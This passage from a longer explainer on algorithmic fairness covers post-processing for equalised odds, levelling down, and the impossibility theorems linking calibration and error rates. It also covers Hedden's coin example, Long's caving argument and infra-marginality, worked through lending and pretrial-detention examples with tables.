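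### How close the result comes to the best possible

Hardt and colleagues proved that a lender can train a model without regard to fairness, correct it afterwards, and still get a rule as good as the best one that satisfies equalised odds, provided the original score is ideal. An ideal score equals the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows, including the applicant's group. The proof starts with any rule that uses all the features and satisfies equalised odds. A lender that sees only an applicant's ideal score and group can imitate that rule by picking at random another person with the same score and group and deciding as the rule would for that person. People with the same ideal score are equally likely to repay, so the imitation has the same error rates in every group as the rule it imitates.

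Real scores are not ideal, and a second theorem limits the damage:

E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)] ≤ E[ℓ(Y*, Y)] + 2√2 × d(R, R*)

Ŷ is now the adjusted decision based on the real score R, Y* is the best decision rule that satisfies equalised odds, and R* is the ideal score. The distance d is the largest difference between R and R* in the share of people who score above a threshold, across all thresholds, groups and outcomes. If the loss from a mistake is at most 1 and d is 0.02, the expected loss per applicant is at most about 0.057 higher under Ŷ than under Y*. Nobody can check this bound in practice, because computing d requires knowing R*. But the theorem supports building the most accurate score available and adjusting it afterwards.

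### Objections to drawing lots

Under a lottery, two people with identical records can get different decisions. Weerts and colleagues object that this is inconsistent, that a good decision should rest on reasons, and that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the result of a draw. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's post-processing tool and got different results on identical runs until he fixed the seed of its random number generator. Fixing the seed makes the decisions repeatable, but it still gives a refused applicant no explanation beyond chance.

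One defence of the lottery is that, when the predictor is a score, it applies only to people between the two thresholds, whose cases are presumably the uncertain ones. Weerts and colleagues see two weaknesses in this defence. Nothing limits the distance between the thresholds, so in the worst case everyone in a group enters the lottery. The score may also be a poor guide to which cases are borderline, especially in a small group. The defence does not apply to a yes-or-no predictor, and in the worked example every applicant in group A enters the lottery.

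Allowing a small gap between groups' error rates reduces the need to draw lots. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) extends the linear programme so that groups may differ by up to a chosen tolerance on each error rate. In one of the paper's examples, a tolerance of 5 percentage points removes the lottery. In the worked example, the same tolerance changes the odds of the draw from one in six to one in twelve and cuts total errors from 600 to 550. With a tolerance of 10 points, the lender need not change anything.

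### Levelling down

A more serious objection is that group A loses some loans without any gain to group B. Philosophers call this "levelling down". Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness methods often level down, by which they mean making decisions worse for the better-served group without improving them for anyone else.

One example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital could first reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, choosing those about whom the system is least certain. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary check-ups. A gap might remain even after the hospital has reclassified as many Black patients as it can without causing too many false alarms. The hospital could close that gap by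 reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk. The rates of missed cases would then match, but only because the hospital would miss more cancers in white patients, with no benefit to Black patients.

Equalising rates can make one group's rate worse, which Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute to how developers choose models. A fairness constraint requires two rates to be equal but does not set their level. Developers look for the most accurate model that meets the constraint, and changing decisions on uncertain cases in both groups reduces accuracy least. The rates therefore tend to settle between their original values. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on census incomes and required equal true positive rates, the rate rose for women and fell for men. Standard reports would not have shown the fall, because they give only the gap between the groups.

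Some critics accept error-rate gaps as a warning sign but object to using them to choose models. They would instead set a minimum rate that every group must reach. If the lender in the worked example had to approve at least 80% of repayers in each group, the cheapest solution would be the one that meets equal opportunity and leaves group A unchanged. This would help group B's repayers, but it would also mean lending to more people in group B who will default.

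Levelling down is easier to justify when places are scarce. Weerts and colleagues point out that if an employer can hold only a fixed number of interviews, wrongly rejecting a candidate from one group opens a place for someone from another. In medical diagnosis, missing one patient's disease doesn't help anyone else get treated.

Defenders of equalised odds can reply that the lottery is a last resort and that better data should come first. If the lender learned to predict group B as well as group A, it could drop the lottery and total errors would fall from 600 to 400. The lottery's cost to the lender gives it a reason to improve its predictions, as Hardt and colleagues intended. Mittelstadt and colleagues also prefer better data and better access to healthcare to levelling down, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to do in the meantime. Better data would also come too late for some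 people, such as patients whose cancer goes undetected before the system improves.

### Building the constraint into training

Another approach is to make a model meet the constraint during training. This is difficult because most training methods need quantities that change smoothly, and error rates jump each time a person crosses the threshold. As a smoother substitute, Zafar and colleagues limited the correlation between group membership and how far misclassified people lie from the model's dividing line. Woodworth and colleagues (2017) also replaced equalised odds with a looser condition on correlations, which suits simple linear models.

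Agarwal and colleagues (2018) turned the problem into a series of ordinary training runs. Each run reweights individual records to penalise the gaps that remain. The final system picks at random among the resulting models, so a training-time method can still involve a lottery. Mittelstadt and colleagues used this method in their Fairlearn test, which shows that training-time methods can cause levelling down as well as post-processing can.

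Some training-time methods do not need an applicant's group to make a decision, which is an advantage where the law restricts the use of that information. Training-time methods can also preserve useful information that ordinary training would discard. Woodworth and colleagues gave examples in which post-processing does badly because that information has been lost.

The profiling lender from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its groups repay at rates of 88% and 12%. Suppose the lender can use only one feature, either the applicant's group or the financial record. Group is the more accurate choice, so the lender approves everyone in A and nobody in B, and 88% of its decisions are correct. Because everyone within a group gets the same prediction, post-processing can equalise the error rates only by lottery, which lowers accuracy to 50%. A lender that considered fairness from the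 start would have chosen the financial record, which gives equal error rates and is right 84% of the time.

### Comparing the methods

Cruz and Hardt tested whether such cases arise in real data. Many earlier papers had reported methods that beat post-processing, but they saw two flaws in the comparisons. Some of the rival methods started from a better underlying model. Others left a small gap between groups' error rates, while post-processing had to remove the gap completely, which reduces accuracy more.

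"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" corrects two flaws in earlier comparisons of fairness methods: the methods started from different underlying models, and they allowed different gaps in error rates between groups. It corrects the first with "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair and chooses new thresholds for each group to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. The result shows how good the model's underlying scores are. It corrects the second with an adjustable tolerance, which lets the researcher post-process those scores to any chosen gap in error rates.

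Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, 1,000 for each prediction task, on six datasets, mainly US census surveys. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The models were of four standard types, used alone and combined with five fairness methods, two of which alter the data before training and three of which act during training. Cruz and Hardt then selected the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, post-processed it to a range of gaps in error rates between groups, and compared it with all the others on fresh data.

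At every size of gap in error rates, the post-processed model was at least as accurate as every other model, within the margin of error. It also took much less computing time, because Agarwal's method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was based on. On three of the five main census tasks, though, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, and post-processing could then use those scores.

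Hardt co-invented post-processing, so it matters that the study's code and detailed results are public. The study covers only data in tables, where standard methods may already come close to the ideal score. It assumes that the decision maker is allowed to set a different threshold for each group, and it takes no position on whether anyone should equalise error rates.

A later benchmark, *Where to Intervene?* (2026), found a similar result using artificial records, which were generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the real people behind them. Post-processing reduced group gaps more reliably than methods that act before or during training. The equalised-odds version of post-processing was stable, but a version designed to preserve calibration as well was erratic.

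Narla's results are more mixed. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, Fairlearn's tool narrowed the equalised-odds gap in 15 and widened it in 6. In four of those six, the gap started below 8 points, so there was little to correct. In the other two, a few very small groups determined the result. The COMPAS test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's gap before adjustment was 100 points with the small groups included and about 30 with them excluded.

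Narla also found that the results depend on which data are used to set the thresholds. A random forest, one type of model, fits its training records almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those records work badly on new people. In a test on student grades, the tool was set to equalise rates of positive decisions but widened the gap from 24 to 36 points. Choosing the thresholds on records the model had not seen reduced the gap to about 1 point.

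### Newer methods

Recent work tries to reduce or avoid random decisions. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use the ROC curves to choose target error rates for each group, then look for the mixture of thresholds and random changes that reaches those targets with the fewest changes. On COMPAS data they aimed to satisfy equalised odds, demographic parity and predictive parity at once, each within about 5 points. The random step changed about 6% of decisions, but accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. An existing method that aimed only at equalised odds kept accuracy at 67%, although it left a gap of 9 points in true positive rates. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from adding the other criteria. Jiang and Dobriban do not work out how to restrict the random changes to certain people, such as borderline cases,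 and leave this for future work.

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) describes a method that runs the model twice for each person, once with each group label, and averages the two predictions, instead of drawing lots or setting separate thresholds. In tests on three standard datasets, the method reduced the average gap in error rates by up to 45%, while accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original.

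How much averaging helps depends on why the gap exists. For the profiling lender, averaging cancels the adjustment for group and leaves a prediction based only on the financial record, which satisfies equalised odds. For the lender that looks only at wealth, the group label doesn't affect the prediction, so averaging doesn't reduce the gap at all. Nor would it reduce the gap if the profiling lender used the language applicants speak at home as a stand-in for their group.

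*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2025) describes a neural network trained to edit the weights of other networks, shrinking the equalised-odds gap while changing their predictions as little as possible. Once trained, it can correct a similar model in seconds, and the paper reports a better balance of fairness and performance than common post-processing methods achieve. The experiments so far cover only small, simple networks. Unlike the original method of Hardt and colleagues, this one requires access to the model's weights, so a lender could not use it on a vendor's secret formula.

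## The case for scores that mean the same in every group

A loan officer uses a score to judge how likely an applicant is to repay. Suppose 70% of men with a score of 0.7 repay, but only 55% of women with that score do. An officer who knows this has a reason to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives this incentive as a reason to want calibration. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about courts. If a risk score meant different things for Black and white defendants, judges would have an incentive to take race into account when reading it.

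Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a given score should be equally strong evidence about anyone who has it. Chouldechova notes that educational and psychological testers have long accepted this standard and call a test that meets it "free from predictive bias". A score has to be checked against the standard separately for each way of dividing people. For example, early studies of a risk score for US federal offenders under supervision found it calibrated by race but not by gender.

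Predictive parity applies this idea to decisions rather than scores, requiring that an approval or a high-risk rating be right equally often in every group. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, used it to defend the score against a charge of racial bias.

### Why equal predictive value means unequal errors

Chouldechova showed with one equation that predictive parity conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ. Take a group with base rate p. As shares of the whole group, the correct approvals are p × TPR and the wrong ones are (1 − p) × FPR. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of approvals that prove right. There are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong approvals for each correct one, so

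[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and therefore

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), the only other term that can differ. In the original lending example, this term is 4 for group A and 1 for group B. Suppose the lender still approves 80% of repayers in each group but now ensures that 90% of the applicants it approves in each group repay.

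| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 80% | 50% |
| Repayers approved | 640 of 800 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Defaulters approved | 71 of 200 (35.6%) | 44 of 500 (8.9%) |
| Approvals that prove right | 90% | 90% |

Group A has more good loans than group B, so if 10% of the loans in each group are bad, a larger number of defaulters get loans in group A. Group A also has fewer defaulters in total, so a defaulter there is four times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in group B.

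The lender could instead equalise the false positive rates by approving 8.9% of defaulters in each group. But to keep PPV at 90% in both, it would have to cut approvals to 20% of A's repayers, compared with 80% of B's. Chouldechova thinks it may be better to let PPV differ, because equalising one error rate while keeping PPV equal can widen the gap in the other.

The conflict disappears if the lender approves no defaulters. A lender that approves half the repayers and no defaulters in each group satisfies both equalised odds and predictive parity, although it is far from a perfect predictor.

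### The impossibility theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a share v of the people with score v have the positive outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the positive outcome have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people with the negative outcome have the same average score in each group.

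Their theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Equalised odds is stricter than the two balance conditions because it applies to the whole distribution of scores, not just the average. A score can therefore be calibrated and satisfy equalised odds only in those same two cases.

The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the positive outcome. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers, and suppose both averages are the same in groups A and B. Then

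200x + 800y = 800 for group A

500x + 500y = 500 for group B

The first equation simplifies to x = 4(1 − y) and the second to x = 1 − y. Both hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, so every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and other solutions would be possible. One is to give everyone the base rate as a score, which is useless for choosing borrowers.

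The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a doctor's estimates. If a disease is more common in women than in men, any imperfect estimate of the risk must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, or its average must differ between male and female carriers or between healthy men and women.

### How much a tolerance helps

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem, but with a tolerance of 5% on each condition, it rules out nothing when base rates are 30 points apart. Solving the lending example directly gives a stricter result. If the score is exactly calibrated and each pair of averages may differ by up to 5 points, repayers must average at least 0.967 in group A and 0.917 in group B, so the score must still be nearly perfect. If the base rates were only 5 points apart, giving everyone their group's base rate would meet the same tolerance.

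Predictive parity is less restrictive. It requires equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With PPV fixed at 59% for both groups, equalising the false positive rates would mean rating as low-risk about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. If PPV may differ, a rough calculation suggests that a gap of about 11 points between the groups would be enough to equalise both error rates.

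### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

It is easy to read too much into the theorem. It concerns average scores, and a calibrated score can still produce decisions with equal error rates. Suppose the lender's applicants have these scores:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 480 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 240 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 500 |

The score is calibrated, so 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay in both groups. With a threshold of 0.7 for everyone, the lender approves 680 people in group A, of whom 640 repay, and 500 in group B, of whom 400 repay. These figures match the original example, so the decisions satisfy equalised odds but not predictive parity.

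*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the general condition under which a set of decisions could have come from a calibrated score and a common cut-off. In every group, approved people must repay at a rate no lower than the cut-off, and refused people at a rate below it. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) also distinguishes this compatible pair of criteria from the stricter pair that conflicts.

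However, the match in the example depends on the threshold. If the lender lowered the threshold to 0.5, it would approve 98% of repayers and 68% of defaulters in group A, while the rates in group B would stay at 80% and 20%.

### Keeping calibration and equalising one error

Pleiss and colleagues asked how much of equalised odds a calibrated score can satisfy. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they measured errors by average scores. They found that a calibrated score can meet one error condition, such as equal average scores across groups among people who do not reoffend. Meeting a second, different condition as well would again require perfect prediction.

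One method makes the score less accurate for the group it predicts better. It replaces the individual scores of some randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because these people reoffend at the base rate on average.

Suppose that people who do not reoffend have an average risk score of 0.35 in one group, where the base rate is 50%, and 0.25 in another, where it is 40%. Raising the lower average to 0.35 means replacing the scores of a random two-thirds of the second group with that group's base rate, 0.40. The average score of its reoffenders then falls from 0.625 to 0.475, while reoffenders in the first group still average 0.65, so the gap between the two groups' reoffenders grows from 0.025 to 0.175.

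Sometimes even this is impossible. In the table of calibrated scores above, repayers average 0.87 in group A and 0.68 in group B. If the lender discarded every individual score in group A, A's repayers would still average 0.8, above B's 0.68.

Pleiss and colleagues found both problems in real data. When they equalised one error between men and women in predictions of income, the gap in the other error grew. On COMPAS data, no calibrated solution existed unless they could first improve the score. The method did little harm only in a test on heart disease, because a weighted total of the two errors was already almost equal between the age groups. They conclude that developers may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and that the most useful change would be better data on the group with more errors.

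*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes that the decision maker vary how much information it collects on each group instead of withholding scores at random. For the same total amount of information, this approach produced fewer errors in both groups than random withholding did.

### Conflicts with other criteria

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. By McNamara's formula, a lender that satisfies equalised odds has equal approval rates only if the base rates are equal or it approves repayers no more often than defaulters. Bargh and colleagues derive the same condition and apply it to their hypothetical mortgage bank. If the bank preselects 70% of eventual repayers and 30% of all applicants in each age group, it must preselect 10% of the older applicants who would not repay and 26% of the younger ones. They recommend comparing base rates before imposing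 demographic parity.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration. They also measure the trade-off. For yes-or-no decisions, their bound is

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in approval rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

The original lender is exactly at this limit. To halve its approval gap while keeping error rates equal between groups, it would have to halve TPR − FPR, from 0.6 to 0.3.

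Their main theorem is the broader claim that passing a finite list of fairness criteria never certifies that a system is fair. Each criterion compares some average between the groups, such as the share approved. Two groups can match on any finite number of averages and still differ in another respect, so some further criterion will fail. This is true even when base rates are equal.

The theorem is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof, but it relies on a very broad definition of a fairness criterion. If borrowers in two groups differed only in a trivial recorded feature, such as the day of the month they applied, someone could still write a criterion that detects the difference, though few people would call the lender unfair because of it.

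Another option is to replace calibration with a weaker condition. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose one called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets it, and a score can meet both Spanning and equalised odds in non-trivial cases.

### Coins and rooms

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that almost any set of risk scores can reasonably be accused of bias. Hedden argues instead that if a perfectly fair system can violate a criterion, then that criterion is not necessary for fairness, and giving it up poses no dilemma.

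Hedden's example excludes the usual ways of mistreating people. Each person gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. He supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
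| People predicted heads | 12, with 75% coins | 10, with 60% coins |
| People predicted tails | 8, with 12.5% coins | 10, with 40% coins |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that prove right | 75% | 60% |

Although the base rates are equal, the predictor violates equalised odds, predictive parity, demographic parity and Hellman's error ratio parity. This happens because Room 1 has clearer cases than Room 2. The predictor ignores the rooms and nobody could predict better, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Of the eleven criteria he tests, he rejects all but calibration as requirements of fairness.

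Hedden allows that unequal error rates may still be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration may not be enough to make a predictor fair. He is judging only predictions, and the decisions people base on them may be unfair for other reasons.

Because people are assigned to the rooms at random, two rooms with thousands of people each would have nearly the same mix of coins and almost equal error rates. The gap in the example is due to chance, whereas gaps between racial groups often persist and have social causes. Hedden accepts this difference, but replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary. That reply is correct, but it leaves open the narrower claim that equal error rates are necessary for groups whose circumstances reflect past injustice.

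Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that Hedden's example differs from real predictions in a way that matters morally. Hedden's predictor uses each person's own chance, which is printed on the coin, whereas a credit score is based on how similar people behaved in the past. They argue that criteria that are unnecessary for coins may therefore still be necessary for predictions about people.

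A credit score of 0.8 means that about 80% of borrowers with similar records repaid. Someone has to choose which records count as similar, and that choice can work better for one group than another. This problem cannot arise with coins labelled with their true probability of heads.

The moral step is less secure. Hedden extends his example to any calibrated predictor, including one that learns from other people's records. If borrowers are sent at random to two rooms, the predictor's error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody has wronged the borrowers because of their room. So learning from other people's records does not by itself make equal error rates necessary for fairness. The reply also needs an argument about how the features were chosen or how the group came to have them. Without one, it shows only that Hedden's example does not settle whether fairness requires equal error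 rates for real groups.

Hedden's positive case for calibration is also modest. A predictor that knows everyone's true chances must be calibrated, so the example could not have counted against calibration. The support for calibration comes from the argument about equal evidence, and not everyone accepts that this argument makes it a requirement of fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not treat a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently.

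### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that false positive rates do not measure fairness. Any procedure that relies on predictions exposes people to a risk of wrong decisions. In Long's view, a fair procedure sets a threshold that gives proper weight to the interests of the people at risk. Once the threshold is right, calibration is necessary for fairness, while equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient.

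Long imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers do not know people's heights, so they exclude everyone whose stride is above a certain length. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. The organisers wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who are short enough and 40 of the 80 men who are short enough, so the false positive rate is 20% for women and 50% for men. Yet stride does not exaggerate men's height. Weight would be a biased measure, because a man who weighs 120 pounds is probably shorter than a woman of the same weight.

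To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude women with the same stride length as men they admitted, although both were equally likely to be too tall. Long considers this the unfair policy. The same adjustment can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. If a city gave cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equalising false positive rates would require Black defendants to have a higher risk score than white defendants to qualify, because Black defendants have a higher recorded rearrest rate.

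Long goes too far in saying that equal false positive rates always require different thresholds when base rates differ. The lender with calibrated scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 is a counterexample, since it uses one threshold and has equal rates. A better score can sometimes equalise the rates without different thresholds. But an official who must use an existing score can usually change only the thresholds, so Long's objection applies in that case.

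The argument also leaves out the quality of the evidence. The lender in the earlier example, which had poor data on group B, used a calibrated score and the same threshold for everyone, but it refused everyone in B who would have repaid. One of those applicants could reasonably complain about the quality of the evidence as well as the threshold.

### A calibrated score that ignores individuals

A lender can even ignore good evidence on purpose and still produce calibrated scores. US banks once refused loans across whole neighbourhoods, many of them Black, a practice known as redlining. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, and majority and minority applicants repay at the same rate within each.

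| | Majority applicants | Minority applicants | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Southside | 200 | 800 | 50% |

The lender scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, so everyone in Northside scores 0.8 and everyone in Southside scores 0.5. Each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups. With a threshold of 0.6, the lender approves everyone in Northside and nobody in Southside. Predictive parity holds too, because 80% of approved applicants repay in each group. Yet the lender approves 86% of majority applicants who would repay (640 of 740) and only 29% of minority applicants who would repay (160 of 560).

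Suppose that income and credit history split each group's Southside applicants in half, one half with an 80% chance of repaying and the other with a 20% chance. A lender that used this information would approve the half more likely to repay. It would then lend to 97% of the majority applicants who would repay and 86% of the minority applicants who would, and make 500 more loans that met its own standard.

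*Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, an announcement of talks by the researcher Sharad Goel, describes calibration as generally desirable but little guarantee that decisions are equitable. Hedden can accept the redlining example, since he never claims that calibration is sufficient. But anyone who relies on calibration needs a separate rule against discarding relevant information, and testing calibration alone cannot detect a lender that breaks that rule. Comparing true positive rates would detect it in this case, because the gap between the groups is 58 points under redlining and 12 when the lender uses the information it has.

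## The case for one risk threshold for everyone

In the redlining example, even the lender that uses all its information and applies one threshold approves a smaller share of minority repayers than of majority repayers. Some researchers argue that such a gap is not evidence of unfairness. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recommend that an institution estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can, treat equal risks equally, and judge its policy by the consequences. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that imposing equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

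### Setting the threshold

Suppose a court must decide which defendants to detain until trial, and preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm. The harm of detaining one person then equals the benefit of preventing 0.5 crimes. Detaining someone with a 60% risk of offending prevents 0.6 crimes on average, so it does more good than harm. Detaining someone with a 20% risk prevents only 0.2, which is too few to justify the harm. The best threshold is 50%, the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime, regardless of the defendant's group.

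Under any other rule, the court detains some people while releasing others who are more dangerous, or sets its standard too high or too low. Corbett-Davies and Goel connect this to two established ideas of discrimination. Economists call discrimination "taste-based" when a decision maker gives up some benefit to avoid dealing with a group, as when an employer rejects excellent applicants because of their race. US law on disparate impact prohibits some policies that harm a protected group without good justification. A threshold that reflects only costs and benefits avoids both kinds of discrimination if those costs and benefits are the same for everyone.

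Another argument for a single threshold concerns who bears the consequences of detention. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the benefits of detaining a dangerous person go mainly to that person's own community. If the harms of detention fall there too, the best threshold for society as a whole is also the best for each community.

### Why equal treatment gives unequal error rates

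The court now applies its 50% threshold to two groups of 1,000 defendants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At 20% risk, released | 500 | 800 |
| At 60% risk, detained | 500 | 200 |
| Would not offend | 600 | 720 |
| Would not offend but detained | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 33.3% | 11.1% |

Group A's false positive rate is three times group B's, even though the court treats people with the same risk alike. The gap arises because group A has more people at 60% risk, and 40% of them would not have offended. Statisticians and economists call this problem infra-marginality. The "margin" is the threshold, which a court that discriminates sets differently for different groups. A false positive rate also depends on people far from the threshold, so it can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same.

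To raise B's false positive rate to 33.3%, the court would have to detain 200 more people at 20% risk, 160 of whom would not offend. To lower A's to 11.1%, it would have to release about 333 people at 60% risk, about 200 of whom would offend. The best way to satisfy equalised odds is to release a random third of A's high-risk defendants and detain a random eighth of B's low-risk ones. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 22% and a true positive rate of 50%.

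As with Hedden's coins, error rates can differ even when base rates are equal. Suppose a third group, C, has 1,000 defendants who each have a 40% risk. C has the same base rate as A, but the court detains nobody in C, so C's false positive rate is zero. Infra-marginality is therefore a separate problem from the impossibility theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which applies only when base rates differ.

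Statistics of this kind can even suggest bias against the wrong group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives a hypothetical example in which police search "blue" drivers when the chance of finding something is at least 25%, but "red" drivers only when it is at least 30%. The police are therefore biased against blue drivers, yet the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that find something both suggest bias against red drivers.

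A group's false positive rate can also fall while the group is treated worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a crackdown on minor drug offences that brings more low-risk members of one group to court. In the example, adding 500 defendants from A at 20% risk would lower A's false positive rate from 33.3% to 20%, because all of them would be released before trial. The same 200 people would still be wrongly detained, and 500 more would have been arrested.

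The argument is most persuasive in cases such as medical screening, where nobody competes for the benefit. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from survey data on about 15,000 US adults. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans. To equalise the rates, doctors would have to skip some Asian Americans who need the test or give it to more white Americans who don't.

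### When a gap is unavoidable

In *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Camp (2025) proves that, under two conditions, a common threshold always produces unequal error rates when base rates differ. One condition is that the score is calibrated across groups and that higher scores correspond to higher outcome rates. The scores need not be probabilities.

The second condition is the monotone likelihood ratio property. To check it, an auditor divides the share of group A at each score by the share of group B at that score. The ratio must never fall as the score rises. In the court example, 50% of A and 80% of B are at 20% risk, which gives a ratio of 0.625. At 60% risk the shares are 50% and 20%, which gives a ratio of 2.5, so the condition holds.

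The theorem applies to any threshold that leaves some people on each side. The group with the higher base rate gets positive decisions more often, has a higher false positive rate, and has a lower false negative rate. Its positive predictive value is at least as high as the other group's.

Camp also proves a minimum size for the gap. If p is the base rate, FNR the false negative rate, and A the group with the higher base rate, at least one of these inequalities must hold:

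FNR_B / FNR_A ≥ p_A / p_B

FPR_A / FPR_B ≥ (1 − p_B) / (1 − p_A)

In the example, the base rates are 40% for A and 28% for B, so either B's false negative rate must be at least 1.43 times A's, or A's false positive rate must be at least 1.2 times B's. The actual ratios are about 2.3 for false negatives and 3 for false positives.

Not every calibrated score meets the second condition. The lender in the previous section, with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, was able to satisfy equalised odds with one threshold because the ratio between its groups rises, falls and rises again. But the condition seems to be common. Normal distributions with the same spread meet it, and earlier research that Camp cites found it in models of recidivism, loan approvals, police searches and law school admissions. Camp also found it in the COMPAS scores of Black and white defendants.

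Auditors can check both conditions from a system's scores and recorded outcomes. But the theorem also holds if those records are biased, so a gap it predicts may still reflect an injustice. Camp warns developers not to use the results to set "expected" gaps or as an excuse to stop looking for harm.

### The best rule under a fairness constraint

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out which rule a court should choose if it must also satisfy a fairness criterion. They define the "immediate utility" of a decision rule d as

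u(d, c) = E[Y × d(X)] − c × E[d(X)]

X is what the court knows about a defendant, and d(X) is the probability that it detains a defendant with those features. Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime on release and 0 otherwise. The constant c, between 0 and 1, is the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. The first term is the benefit of preventing crime and the second is the cost of detention. The utility is "immediate" because it leaves out long-term effects.

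Their theorem assumes that risks vary continuously from 0 to 1, with no cluster of people at exactly the same risk. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is at least c. Under demographic parity or predictive equality, the best rule sets a separate threshold for each group, and these thresholds generally differ between the two criteria. The theorem does not cover full equalised odds, which usually requires deciding some cases by lottery as well as separate thresholds.

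Under predictive equality, the best rule sets a risk threshold for each group. Suppose the court detains 100 people at 20% risk and releases 200 people from the same group at 60% risk. If it reverses both decisions, it still detains 80 people who would not offend, so the false positive rate stays the same. But it now detains 120 people who would offend instead of 20. The 100 extra detentions prevent 100 more crimes, so the swap is worthwhile whenever detaining someone does less harm than a crime. The court can keep making such swaps until a threshold separates the people it detains from the people it releases in each group.

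The table applies the formula to the court's 2,000 defendants, with c set to 0.5 and utility added up over everyone. Because many defendants share the same risk, the court has to draw lots among them under every rule except the first. Under the rule that detains the most people, the court also chooses the extra detainees by lot.

| Rule | Detained | Crimes prevented | Immediate utility |
|---|---|---|---|
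| One threshold | 700 | 420 | 70 |
| Predictive equality, by releasing more of A | 367 | 220 | 37 |
| Predictive equality, by detaining more of B | 900 | 460 | 10 |
| Equalised odds | 633 | 340 | 23 |

### The estimated cost in Broward County

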